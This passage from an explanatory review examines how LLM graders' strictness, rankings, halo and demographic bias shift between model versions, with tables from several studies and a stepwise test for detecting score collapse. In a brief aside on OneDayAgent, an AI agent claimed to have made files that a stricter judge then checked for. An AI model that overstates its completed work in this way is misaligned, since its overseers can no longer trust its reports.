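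QWK also rose in two of the pairs, for Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite. Both were more lenient than their predecessors, which had been much too strict, so their scores moved closer to the human ones. This improvement would still disrupt a school with a fixed pass mark, because some work that would have failed last year would pass this year.

Sunkavalli also checked whether strictness distorts the choice between models by comparing their QWK rankings before and after removing each model's average severity. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029 in QWK, and chance alone could produce swaps of up to 0.107. The test could only have detected large effects, so smaller ones are possible.

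### Changes that total scores miss

Comparing only total scores can hide a change in the sub-scores. *Halo* is the tendency of a rater's sub-scores to move together more than the quality of the work justifies, as when a marker who likes an essay's argument also gives it high marks for grammar. On Sunkavalli's measure, where 0 means no halo, halo rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between the two Nova versions and fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between the two Llama versions. The Claude versions changed by 0.05 or less. Nova 2 Lite's totals were much closer to the human totals than Nova Lite's were, but its marks for grammar and argument probably carried less separate information. A school that uses those marks for feedback should compare them between versions too.

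It is less clear whether language models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison suggested that they might, but it compared models marking Portuguese essays with humans marking English ones. When both marked the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers.

### The same upgrade on different essays

Sunkavalli tested the version changes only on the Portuguese essays, but the paper's English results allow a rough comparison for four of the pairs.

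| Change | Portuguese essays | English essays, average of four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −13.3% | +3.3% |
| Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −1.9% | −0.6% |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +12.5% | +10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −7.1% | −2.0% |

*Average shift as a percentage of the score range.*

The upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 made the model much stricter on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient, on average, on the English ones. Across the four English questions, it was more lenient by almost 8% of the score range on two, stricter by 2.5% on one and practically unchanged on the other. Adding 133 points to offset the drop seen on the Portuguese essays would therefore have made the English scores worse.

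The English figures are less reliable than the Portuguese ones because the models' order from lenient to strict depended more on the rubric's wording. Between the original and reworded rubrics, Sunkavalli found a Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so 3 pairs switched order in Portuguese and 12 in English. Some of the English shifts might therefore differ with another wording.

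Other limits apply to the whole study:

- All the models ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, and none was a GPT or Gemini model. Each shift combines the change of model with any change in how the platform served it.
- The limit of 100 tokens left no room for written reasoning before the scores. Versions that reason first may differ by other amounts.
- Sonnet 4.6 has since had two successors, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the figures are no guide to an upgrade today.
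- With no information about the writers, nobody can check whether the drop of 133 points fell equally on different groups.

The doubtful quality of the Portuguese human scores affects every QWK in the study, but not the shift between two versions, which is one model's score minus the other's.

### An upgrade path with little change

The MiniMax results are the main counterexample. Yang and colleagues compared the M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 releases on three sets of paired answers (419, 894 and 1,997 items) and one set of 200 items with graded labels. On the paired answers, accuracy differed by at most 0.022 between consecutive releases, and none of the nine differences tested was significant.

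They used McNemar's test, which ignores items that both versions got right or both got wrong. It measures whether the items only the new version got right clearly outnumber those only the old one got right. This makes good use of paired data, but it detects only a net change. If a new version corrected 40 of the old one's mistakes and made 40 new ones, accuracy would be the same and the test would show no difference, although 80 verdicts had changed.

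A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two releases are equally accurate. Suppose that on 12% of the items, one release is right and the other is wrong. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 0.05 with 419 items, or about 0.02 with 1,997 items. It could therefore have missed small gains or losses on the smallest set. Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that new releases never bring meaningful gains.

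The test does detect large changes. On the set of 419, accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.617 between the two smallest Qwen3 models, and this remained significant after correcting for 18 tests. However, moving to a larger model of the same generation is a different kind of change from moving to a new release.

The MiniMax and Claude results are compatible, because choosing between two answers doesn't show how strict a rater is. The MiniMax results are a reason to expect only modest improvements in judgment, but they don't show whether a pass mark will be as hard to reach after a version change.

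### Neighbouring GPT and Gemini releases

Few published studies compare one GPT or Gemini release with the next on the same work and with the same prompt. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that appeared up to August 2025. Of these, 32 used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5, but only 5 used Claude and 3 used Gemini. Reported QWKs ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Because the studies used different essays, rubrics and prompts, subtracting one study's result from another's cannot isolate the effect of an upgrade.

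*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) is an early study that used the same work to test several releases. Ten models and two certified human markers scored 120 Chinese texts by 30 American college students on a scale from 0 to 6. The Rasch model expresses severity in logits, which measure how much a rater lowers the odds of a higher score. Severity was 0.23 logits for Gemini 1.5 and 1.25 for Gemini 2.0. The difference of 1.02 means that, with Gemini 2.0, the odds of getting any given score instead of the one below were $e^{-1.02}$, or about 36%, of what they were with Gemini 1.5.

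Gemini 2.0's average score was 2.5 points and Gemini 1.5's was 3.2, while the two humans averaged 3.5 and 3.9. Gemini 2.0 also agreed with both humans less than Gemini 1.5 did on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, replying to an email, agreement with one of the humans rose from a QWK of 0.44 to 0.72. The GPT models' strictness changed less, from −0.37 logits for GPT-3.5 to 0.02 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

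This is a useful historical record, but it is weak evidence about upgrades. The researchers scored the texts over a year and a half as new models came out, and a human marker first coached each model with examples. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), adds that the sample was too small to support rankings of the models.

The exam study by Habibullah and colleagues compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on a much larger scale. Both models marked a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine learning exam taken by 1,038. Two humans had marked every script. Both models received the same prompts, with temperature 0 and reasoning off. The researchers tried a neutral prompt, a strict one that told the model to award the minimum defensible score, and a lenient one.

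| Exam and prompt | Severity, GPT-5.4 | Severity, GPT-5.5 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (35 points), neutral | −4.45 | −1.65 | +2.80 |
| Computer vision, strict | −6.81 | −4.25 | +2.56 |
| Computer vision, lenient | +1.00 | +1.13 | +0.13 |
| Machine learning (about 65 points), neutral | −1.95 | +1.23 | +3.18 |
| Machine learning, strict | −3.61 | −1.38 | +2.23 |
| Machine learning, lenient | +7.94 | +5.83 | −2.11 |

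With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 was more lenient than GPT-5.4 on both exams and closer to the human marks. Its average error on the computer vision exam was 2.43 points, compared with 4.69 for GPT-5.4. The two human markers differed by 2.61 points on average. The lower error is an improvement, but a shift of 2.80 points is also 8% of the 35-point scale, enough to move many students across a pass mark.

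The shift depended on the prompt. With the lenient wording, it almost disappeared on one exam and reversed on the other. A team therefore has to compare versions with the exact prompt it will use, since a result from a neutral test prompt may not hold for that prompt.

The closest thing to a direct test of neighbouring Gemini releases is a by-product of other research. *OneDayAgent* (2026) scored one of its AI agent's test runs with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then re-scored the same run with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview under identical settings when the older model became unavailable to the team. The score fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. The newer model checked whether files existed instead of accepting the agent's claim to have made them, and it required exact titles and labels. It also gave credit for some partial successes that the older model had missed. Because there was only one run and no full set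 of human scores, it is unclear how much of the drop reflects greater accuracy and how much reflects strictness alone.

Habibullah and colleagues also ran two Gemini有 versions on the computer vision exam, and the average error was 4.10 points for 2.5 Pro and 1.86 for 3.1 Pro. However, users can't switch off reasoning in 2.5 Pro, so it ran with reasoning on and 3.1 Pro ran with it off. The comparison also skips Gemini 3 Pro.

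### Changing provider

Some organisations replace a retired version with another company's model, which can change strictness even more. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) show this in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had six clinicians and five models rate about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, scoring the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria.

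The researchers report severity as an odds ratio, where 1 means that a model is as likely as the clinicians to give a higher rating. GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians, at 0.33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient, at 5.81. Under their statistical model, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini would multiply the odds of a higher rating by almost 18. Claude Opus 4.1 was closest to the clinicians, at 0.88, but its 95% interval of 0.71 to 1.08 extended below the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that the researchers had set for equivalence. Each model rated everything three times with very similar results, so variation between repeated ratings cannot explain these gaps.

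The models' ratings also differed in how much they favored long answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than average had 3.38 times the odds of a higher rating from Gemini, but 1.20 times the odds from both GPT-5 and the clinicians. Subtracting a constant from Gemini's ratings would not remove the advantage of long answers. When the models rated whether answers showed demographic bias, nearly all their ratings were perfect, although the clinicians saw bias in some answers.

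These results don't support a general rule that GPT models are strict and Gemini models lenient. On the computer vision exam, with the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 5 was the strictest of the three companies' leading models, at −3.24 points, followed by GPT-5.5 at −1.65 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at −0.82. On the machine learning exam, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were about equally lenient. Gemini was also the most lenient in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), where three models marked students' oral exams out of 20. Gemini's average mark was 16.3, compared with 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude. After each model saw the others' marks and scored again, Gemini was still 1.08 points above Claude. In the next term's group, the gap was 0.38.

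Two raters can also rank the same models differently. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, asked four models to recommend treatments for 40 invented patients with vascular disease. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then scored the answers with the same six-part rubric, for a maximum of 480 points per model. Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 431 points, placing it third, close behind the leaders. GPT-4o gave the same answers 273 points, the lowest total of the four. Across all the answers, agreement between the two raters was 0.153 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

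The main reason was that 15 of Gemini's 40 answers addressed the wrong patient. GPT-4o gave these answers almost no points. Dinc and Ardic say that Claude gave partial credit for good clinical reasoning, and that both approaches are defensible. Their figures make the partial-credit explanation doubtful. With only partial credit for those 15 answers, Gemini could have scored at most 65 of the 80 points for following treatment guidelines, but Claude gave it 78. Claude may not have detected that the answers didn't match the patients.

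The study has no human scores to check the raters against, each rater scored each answer only once, and the researchers had to reconstruct GPT-4o's individual scores from totals for two of the four models. The paper also says the raters agreed that Gemini belonged in a lower tier, at 63% or less, but Claude had given it almost 90%. A clinician who read the answers with the largest differences could probably have determined whether Claude scored generously or missed the error.

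## Telling a shifted scale from a changed ranking or a collapsed score

A shift in the average score or a change in QWK shows that a new version scores differently, but not how. The new version may make the same judgments on a stricter scale, give more weight to different qualities, or have almost stopped distinguishing good work from bad. Zhang and Yang propose a model and a test for telling these three failures apart. A rule that converts old scores to new ones can correct a shifted scale but not the other two failures.

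### The model

Suppose that a rater assesses a piece of work on several criteria, weights the assessments, adds them up and turns the total into a score. For version $v$ and a piece of work $x$, the model is

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v\cdot z(x) + b_v\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of assessments, one per criterion, and $w_v$ is the list of weights, so $w_v\cdot z(x)$ is the weighted sum of the assessments. The offset $b_v$ is the same for every piece of work. The function $g_v$ converts the total to the score scale and always increases, so a higher total never gets a lower score.

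The table shows how three possible upgrades would change the scores of five invented job candidates, each assessed from 0 to 10 on technical skill and communication. The old version weights the two criteria equally, has no offset and reports the total as the score. The first upgrade changes the offset to −1. The second changes the weights to 0.25 for technical skill and 0.75 for communication. The third flattens the scoring function, so that a total of $u$ is reported as $6+0.2(u-6)$, rounded to a whole number.

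| Candidate | Technical skill | Communication | Old version | Moved offset | Changed weights | Flattened function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| **Average** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Changing only the offset keeps the candidates in the same order. A version ranks one candidate above another when the first has the larger weighted sum. The offset adds the same amount to both sums, and applying an increasing function to them cannot reverse their order. In this example, each new score is exactly 1 lower than the old one. An employer who interviews the top two candidates would therefore choose the same people, but candidate 3 would now fail if the pass mark were 6.

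Changing the weights reverses the order of some pairs. Candidate 2 is 6 points better than candidate 3 on technical skill and 4 points worse on communication. The old weights put candidate 2 ahead by 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point. The new weights put candidate 3 ahead by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points. Candidates 4 and 5 also swap places. No sensible rule for converting old scores to new ones can reproduce this, because it would have to turn a 7 into a 5.5 and a 6 into a 7.

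Zhang and Yang prove in general that if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, an increasing rule converts every old score to the new one. They also prove that otherwise some pairs keep their order and others reverse, provided that the work is varied enough. The work would not be varied enough if, for example, candidates with better technical skill were always proportionally better communicators. Changing the weights would then reverse no pairs, so a test on those candidates would not reveal the change.

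With the flattened function, the totals become 6.4, 6.2, 6.0, 5.8 and 5.6. They are still in the right order, but every candidate's score rounds to 6. Neither the flattened function nor the changed weights alter the average score, so a team that monitored only severity would miss both failures.

A new version can also stretch the scale, for example by marking weak work lower and strong work higher without changing the order. So when strictness varies with the quality of the work, as Sunkavalli found on some exams, the ranking may still be the same.

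### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the model on 348 machine learning research proposals: their 48 anchors and 300 others. Three pairs of open-weight models, run from fixed files, rated how sound each proposal was. Zhang and Yang preregistered the main tests before each stage.

The proposals came from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which drew them from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and left out the results. The human reference is the conference reviewers' soundness score, which is imperfect because the reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, while the models saw only the proposal.

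| Average shift | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 anchors | +0.31 | −0.30 | +0.65 |
| Pool of 220 proposals | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Weakest third of the pool | +0.23 | −0.80 | +0.75 |
| Middle third | +0.37 | +0.20 | +0.26 |
| Strongest third | +0.41 | +0.43 | +0.30 |

*In standard deviations of the models' scores. Positive values mean that the new version is more lenient. The thirds follow the reviewers' overall scores.*

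Qwen became more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike, which is close to a uniform shift of the scale. Gemma became much stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so its average score changed little.

Zhang and Yang conclude from Gemma's change of sign that no single conversion rule would work, but a stretched scale, which a single rule could correct, would also produce a change of sign. A straight line fitted over the whole pool to convert old Gemma scores to new ones gives better evidence. It allows for stretching, yet it reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between versions only from 1.33 to 1.29 points.

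The new version of Gemma was relatively more favourable to longer proposals and to those that reviewers had rated as more rigorous. Length itself was probably not the cause, because the gap between the versions hardly changed when an editing model shortened 24 proposals by about 30% while keeping their technical claims.

The change in Gemma's ranking may have been an improvement. The new version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An organisation might well prefer the new ranking, but some proposals accepted last year would fail this year, and some rejected last year would pass.

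It is doubtful that both versions assess the criteria identically and differ only in how they combine them, as the model assumes. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' written reasons for each proposal. Of the proposals whose score moved by at least a point, both versions had given essentially the same assessment in 46% for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the rest, the new version had usually found different faults. No human checked this coding, so the percentages are rough.

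### A collapse that the explanations concealed

The new Mistral version, 3.2, gave 93% of the pool the same score. Mistral had presented it as a "minor update", according to the description published by Ollama, a distributor of open-weight models. The description lists improvements in following instructions, avoiding repetition and calling software tools, and says 3.2 should match or slightly improve on 3.1 in everything else.

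Every reply in the pool contained a valid score, so a parser fault was not to blame. The explanations were also specific to each proposal and shared little wording, so a manager who checked the upgrade by reading a sample of them would probably have approved it. When Zhang and Yang asked for a list of defects instead of a score, the new version found somewhat more in flawed anchors than in sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average). The old version had found slightly fewer in the flawed ones. The new version could therefore still detect faults, but they had almost no effect on its scores.

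Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the prompt at the original temperature reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. The new version's spread of scores was still well below the old version's, which barely changed with the same rewording. The collapse also depended on the task. When the two versions reviewed 48 pieces of Python code, only 31% of the new version's scores were its most common score, and the new version separated correct code from faulty code almost as well as the old one.

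A prompt alone can also cause a collapse. Ho and colleagues told twelve models to label a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong. GPT-5.4 then labelled all 1,099 proposals unsound, although it had recognised 75% of the sound ones with a neutral prompt. The same strict prompt made Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts more accurate overall. A team that reuses a strict prompt with a new version should check the distribution of scores first.

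Scores can also collapse partially. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two values on the scale when scoring Thai bar exam essays.

Consistency checks can make a collapsed version look good. As *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, a rater that answers "yes" to everything agrees with itself perfectly however the question is worded. That study checked for collapse with *entropy*, which measures how widely answers are spread:

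$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in category $k$. Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 bit if a yes/no rater splits its answers evenly. The lowest value among the 25 models in the study was 0.88, so none was close to collapsing on its tasks.

### How much reordering is noise

Two runs of the same model version can differ in their rankings as well as their individual scores, so a team can attribute a reordering to the upgrade only if it is larger than the reordering between those runs.

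Noise differs too much between versions for a figure measured on one model to be used for another. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four raters compare AI models' answers ten times, with each rater's version fixed and the temperature at 0. On one test of 500 prompts, verdicts flipped between runs at a rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top in every run. With Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between repeat runs. Someone who upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and saw a new top three could easily mistake noise for an effect of the upgrade. All four raters ran on Google's cloud, and Ayyagari did not separate the models' own variability from that of the serving system.

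Zhang and Yang measured this noise by having their models score the pool a second time. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the measure Sunkavalli used to compare orders of strictness. Without ties, a tau of 0.61 means two rankings put about one pair in five in opposite order.

| Version change | Tau between versions | Tau for the same version twice (old, new) | Turnover in the top 30% between versions | Turnover for the same version twice (old, new) |
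|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 38% | 24%, 29% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 52% | 24%, 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 34% | 38%, 3% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | not measured, 0.82 | 27% | not measured, 18% |

*Turnover is the share of the top 30% that drops out of it. The 38%, 52% and 34% follow from the paper's figures for noise and for the excess over it.*

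The paper's main text gives a turnover of 37% to 59% for the three open-weight pairs, while an appendix gives 34% to 52%. The table uses the appendix figures because they are on the same basis as the noise, which is the turnover from running the same version again. Both ranges overstate the effect of upgrading because they include this noise. The top 30% of the pool is 66 proposals. Upgrading Qwen replaced about 25 of them, but rerunning either version replaced 16 to 19. Upgrading Gemma replaced about 35, while rerunning either version replaced 7 to 16, so most of Gemma's turnover comes from the upgrade.

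The old version of Mistral was so inconsistent that its top 30% of proposals changed more between two of its own runs than after the upgrade. The new version's low turnover of 3% is weak evidence of consistency, because 86% of pairs were tied and a fixed tie-breaking rule decided which proposals ranked highest.

Changing to another company's model reordered the proposals more. Across the twelve possible replacements between the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the median tau was 0.30, and between 40% and 77% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

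### Whether the versions knew different facts

A newer model has usually been trained on more recent research. That extra information might change how it scores a proposal, even if its standard is the same. If so, giving both versions the same facts should close the gap between their scores.

Zhang and Yang tried this with 80 proposals for Qwen and 48 for Gemma. A separate model extracted about six plain facts from each proposal, such as which datasets the experiment would use, and a filter removed facts that implied a judgment. Both versions then scored the proposal with the facts attached. As a placebo, both versions also scored it with general statements about the research area that gave no information about the proposal.

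| Gap between versions (SD) | No facts | Real facts | Placebo facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Real facts narrowed the Qwen gap by a quarter, but the placebo narrowed it at least as much, so knowledge probably doesn't explain the change. More likely, attaching a list of statements changes how the versions score, whatever the list contains. After allowing for this effect, real facts closed no detectable part of the gap, and the data rule out a benefit of 0.17 standard deviations or more.

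This does not rule out knowledge as a cause. The facts matched only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had identified, so they omitted most of what a judgment of soundness depends on. There is also weak evidence that knowledge contributed. The gap between the Qwen versions was 0.16 standard deviations larger for proposals whose titles the new version could supply. Real facts reduced this excess to 0.04, while the placebo left it unchanged, but a direct comparison of the two kinds of proposal was too imprecise to confirm that the facts had helped.

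Zhang and Yang also tried attaching lists of defects, which covered 29% of the reviewers' concerns. An exploratory analysis suggested that this narrowed the gap, but the effect did not appear when they repeated the test with Mistral. Another result may matter more to anyone who puts outside comments into a rater's prompt. When they attached a list of another proposal's defects to a sound proposal, old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and new Qwen by 0.30. The upgrade had made the rater less susceptible to irrelevant criticism, which a comparison of ordinary scores would not reveal.

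### The test, in order

Zhang and Yang's test asks about the three failures in a fixed order, starting with the one that makes the others irrelevant.

1. **Has the score collapsed?** Find the share of work to which the new version gives its most common score. Then calculate the *separation* between the sound and flawed anchors, which is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the share is above 50% or the separation is below 0.30, do not use the new version.
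2. **Has the ranking changed?** Score the work twice with each version. If tau between the versions is lower than tau for either version with itself, rescore the old work with the new version or keep the old version.
3. **Has only the scale moved?** Count the pieces of work that pass under one version and fail under the other. If they are more than 10% of the total, recalibrate using the anchors.

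The share in step 1 is a more reliable sign of a collapse than the separation. New Mistral's separation was 0.24, close enough to the limit of 0.30 that when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, it fell below the limit only about half the time. Its share was 93%, far from the limit for that measure.

A limit of 50% can also raise false alarms. With the reworded prompt, old Mistral gave 60% of the anchors the same score, although it spread its scores almost as widely as before and its separation was 1.17. On a scale with three or four grades, even human markers may give most essays the same grade. Comparing the new version's share with those of the old version and the human markers is therefore better than applying a fixed limit.

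### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and a DeepSeek replacement

Zhang and Yang set the limits on separation and pass/fail disagreement, then applied them to two pairs of hosted models that they had not used to choose the limits.

GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool, but it could still tell sound proposals from flawed ones. Its separation was 3.11, compared with 3.52 for GPT-5.4. The two versions made different pass/fail decisions on 12.5% of the anchors, enough to require recalibration under the rule. That result was close to the limit, and when Zhang and Yang drew smaller sets of anchors, only about 70% of the sets led to the same conclusion. The pool, with 33% disagreement, confirmed that recalibration was needed. A team that gets a result this close to a limit should score a larger sample before acting on it.

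The direction of the shift is the opposite of what Habibullah and colleagues found on university exams with a neutral prompt.

The other pair was DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, a larger model of the same generation. Switching from Flash to Pro is therefore more like choosing a better product than accepting an update. Pro was more lenient than Flash by 0.42 standard deviations, and its separation was 2.12, compared with 1.78 for Flash. The two models disagreed about 8 of the 48 anchors, so the rule again required recalibration. Zhang and Yang did not check this result on the pool.

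### How far to trust the test

Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after seeing results from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral pairs, so the test's success on those pairs is weak evidence that it works. They found that setting the limit on disagreement anywhere from 2% to 12%, instead of at 10%, would have led to the same actions. They acknowledge that this does not show that the test works on new pairs.

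The GPT and DeepSeek pairs are a fairer trial of the test than the Mistral pair, which helped to shape it, but they are easy cases because neither new model had collapsed. The only evidence that the test can detect a collapse therefore comes from the Mistral pair. Zhang and Yang judged the diagnoses correct largely by inspecting the same anchor scores that had produced them.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the procedure. The fixed rule applied to GPT and DeepSeek included only the limits on separation and disagreement, so it never checked whether the ranking had changed. In the published order, all three open-weight pairs would fail this step because tau between versions was below the noise floor. Qwen's tau was 0.61 between versions, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 within them. GPT would also fail, because its tau on the anchors, which both versions scored several times, was 0.85 between versions,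 compared with 0.89 and 0.92 within them. Qwen and GPT would therefore stop at step 2 and never reach the recalibration that the paper recommends for them.

The paper partly addresses this by calling Qwen's change "origin-dominant", meaning mostly a moved offset, and by reporting that Qwen's rankings changed more than noise would explain. That is a reasonable description of the data, but the test can't show that a change is mostly an offset, because it checks only whether tau is below the floor. With enough work to score, even a trivial change in the ranking will push tau below it. A usable version of step 2 needs a margin, which the team should set in advance according to how it uses the scores. For instance, an employer that interviews the top 30% could decide how much more turnover in that group it will accept than a repeat run produces. That excess is 12 percentage points for the Qwen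 upgrade, 35 for Gemma and about 9 for GPT.

The team can also use the two runs of each version to check whether the shifts in individual scores are real. They subtract the old scores from the new ones in each run and see whether the same pieces of work moved both times. Zhang and Yang found that the reliability of these shifts was 0.81 for Gemma but 0.25 for Qwen, on a scale where 0 means pure noise. Gemma's shifts on particular proposals would therefore largely recur in another run, while most of the variation in Qwen's shifts between proposals was noise.

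## Testing whether a name or stated identity changes the rating

A new version can keep the same average severity and a similar ranking while giving lower scores to people with certain names. A *paired test* checks for this by having the rater score two copies of the same application or essay that differ only in a cue to the person's identity, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated ethnicity. A consistent difference between the copies' scores must therefore come from the cue. The test needs no human scores because both copies deserve the same score.

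Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

### McNemar's test

When a rater answers only yes or no, most pairs get the same answer for both copies and show no preference. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-named copy gets a yes, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named copy does, and $n$ the number of all pairs. The gap between the two groups' yes rates is $(b-c)/n$. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare releases, checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain:

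$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs, 953 pairs favoured the White-named copy and 443 the Black-named one. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1{,}396} \approx 185.6.$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the preference for White names is clear. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job advertisement supplied four pairs. The researchers therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

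### Fourteen models and one hiring prompt

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on fourteen models. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The temperature was 0, and they switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. A second test compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

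| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 (+1.71 to +2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
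| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to +0.22) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
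| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

*Percentage points, with 95% intervals. Positive values favour White or male candidates, and negative values favour Black or female ones. Release dates are the paper's.*

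GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White candidates and the only one that clearly favoured men. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black candidates by a statistically significant margin, and seven still did after correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, and nine still did after correction.

The three GPT models that OpenAI offers only as hosted services form the clearest sequence.

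| Model | Share of yes answers | Only White-named copy got a yes | Only Black-named copy got a yes | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

The first change, from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, is much too large to be due to chance. The second, from −0.61 to −0.14, is less certain. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the change is about 0.04 to 0.90 points. The gap is highly significant for GPT-4o-mini and not significant for GPT-5.4-mini, which can make the change look more certain than it is. To find out whether an upgrade changed the bias, a team has to test the difference between the two versions' gaps.

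GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest race gap of the fourteen models, but its answers to the two copies differed more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's. The differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out. Particular names may have caused some of them, and others may be noise. Gao and colleagues treat answers at temperature 0 as deterministic, but most of Sunkavalli's models were not fully consistent at that setting. Scoring one copy twice under the same name would have shown how many answers change by chance.

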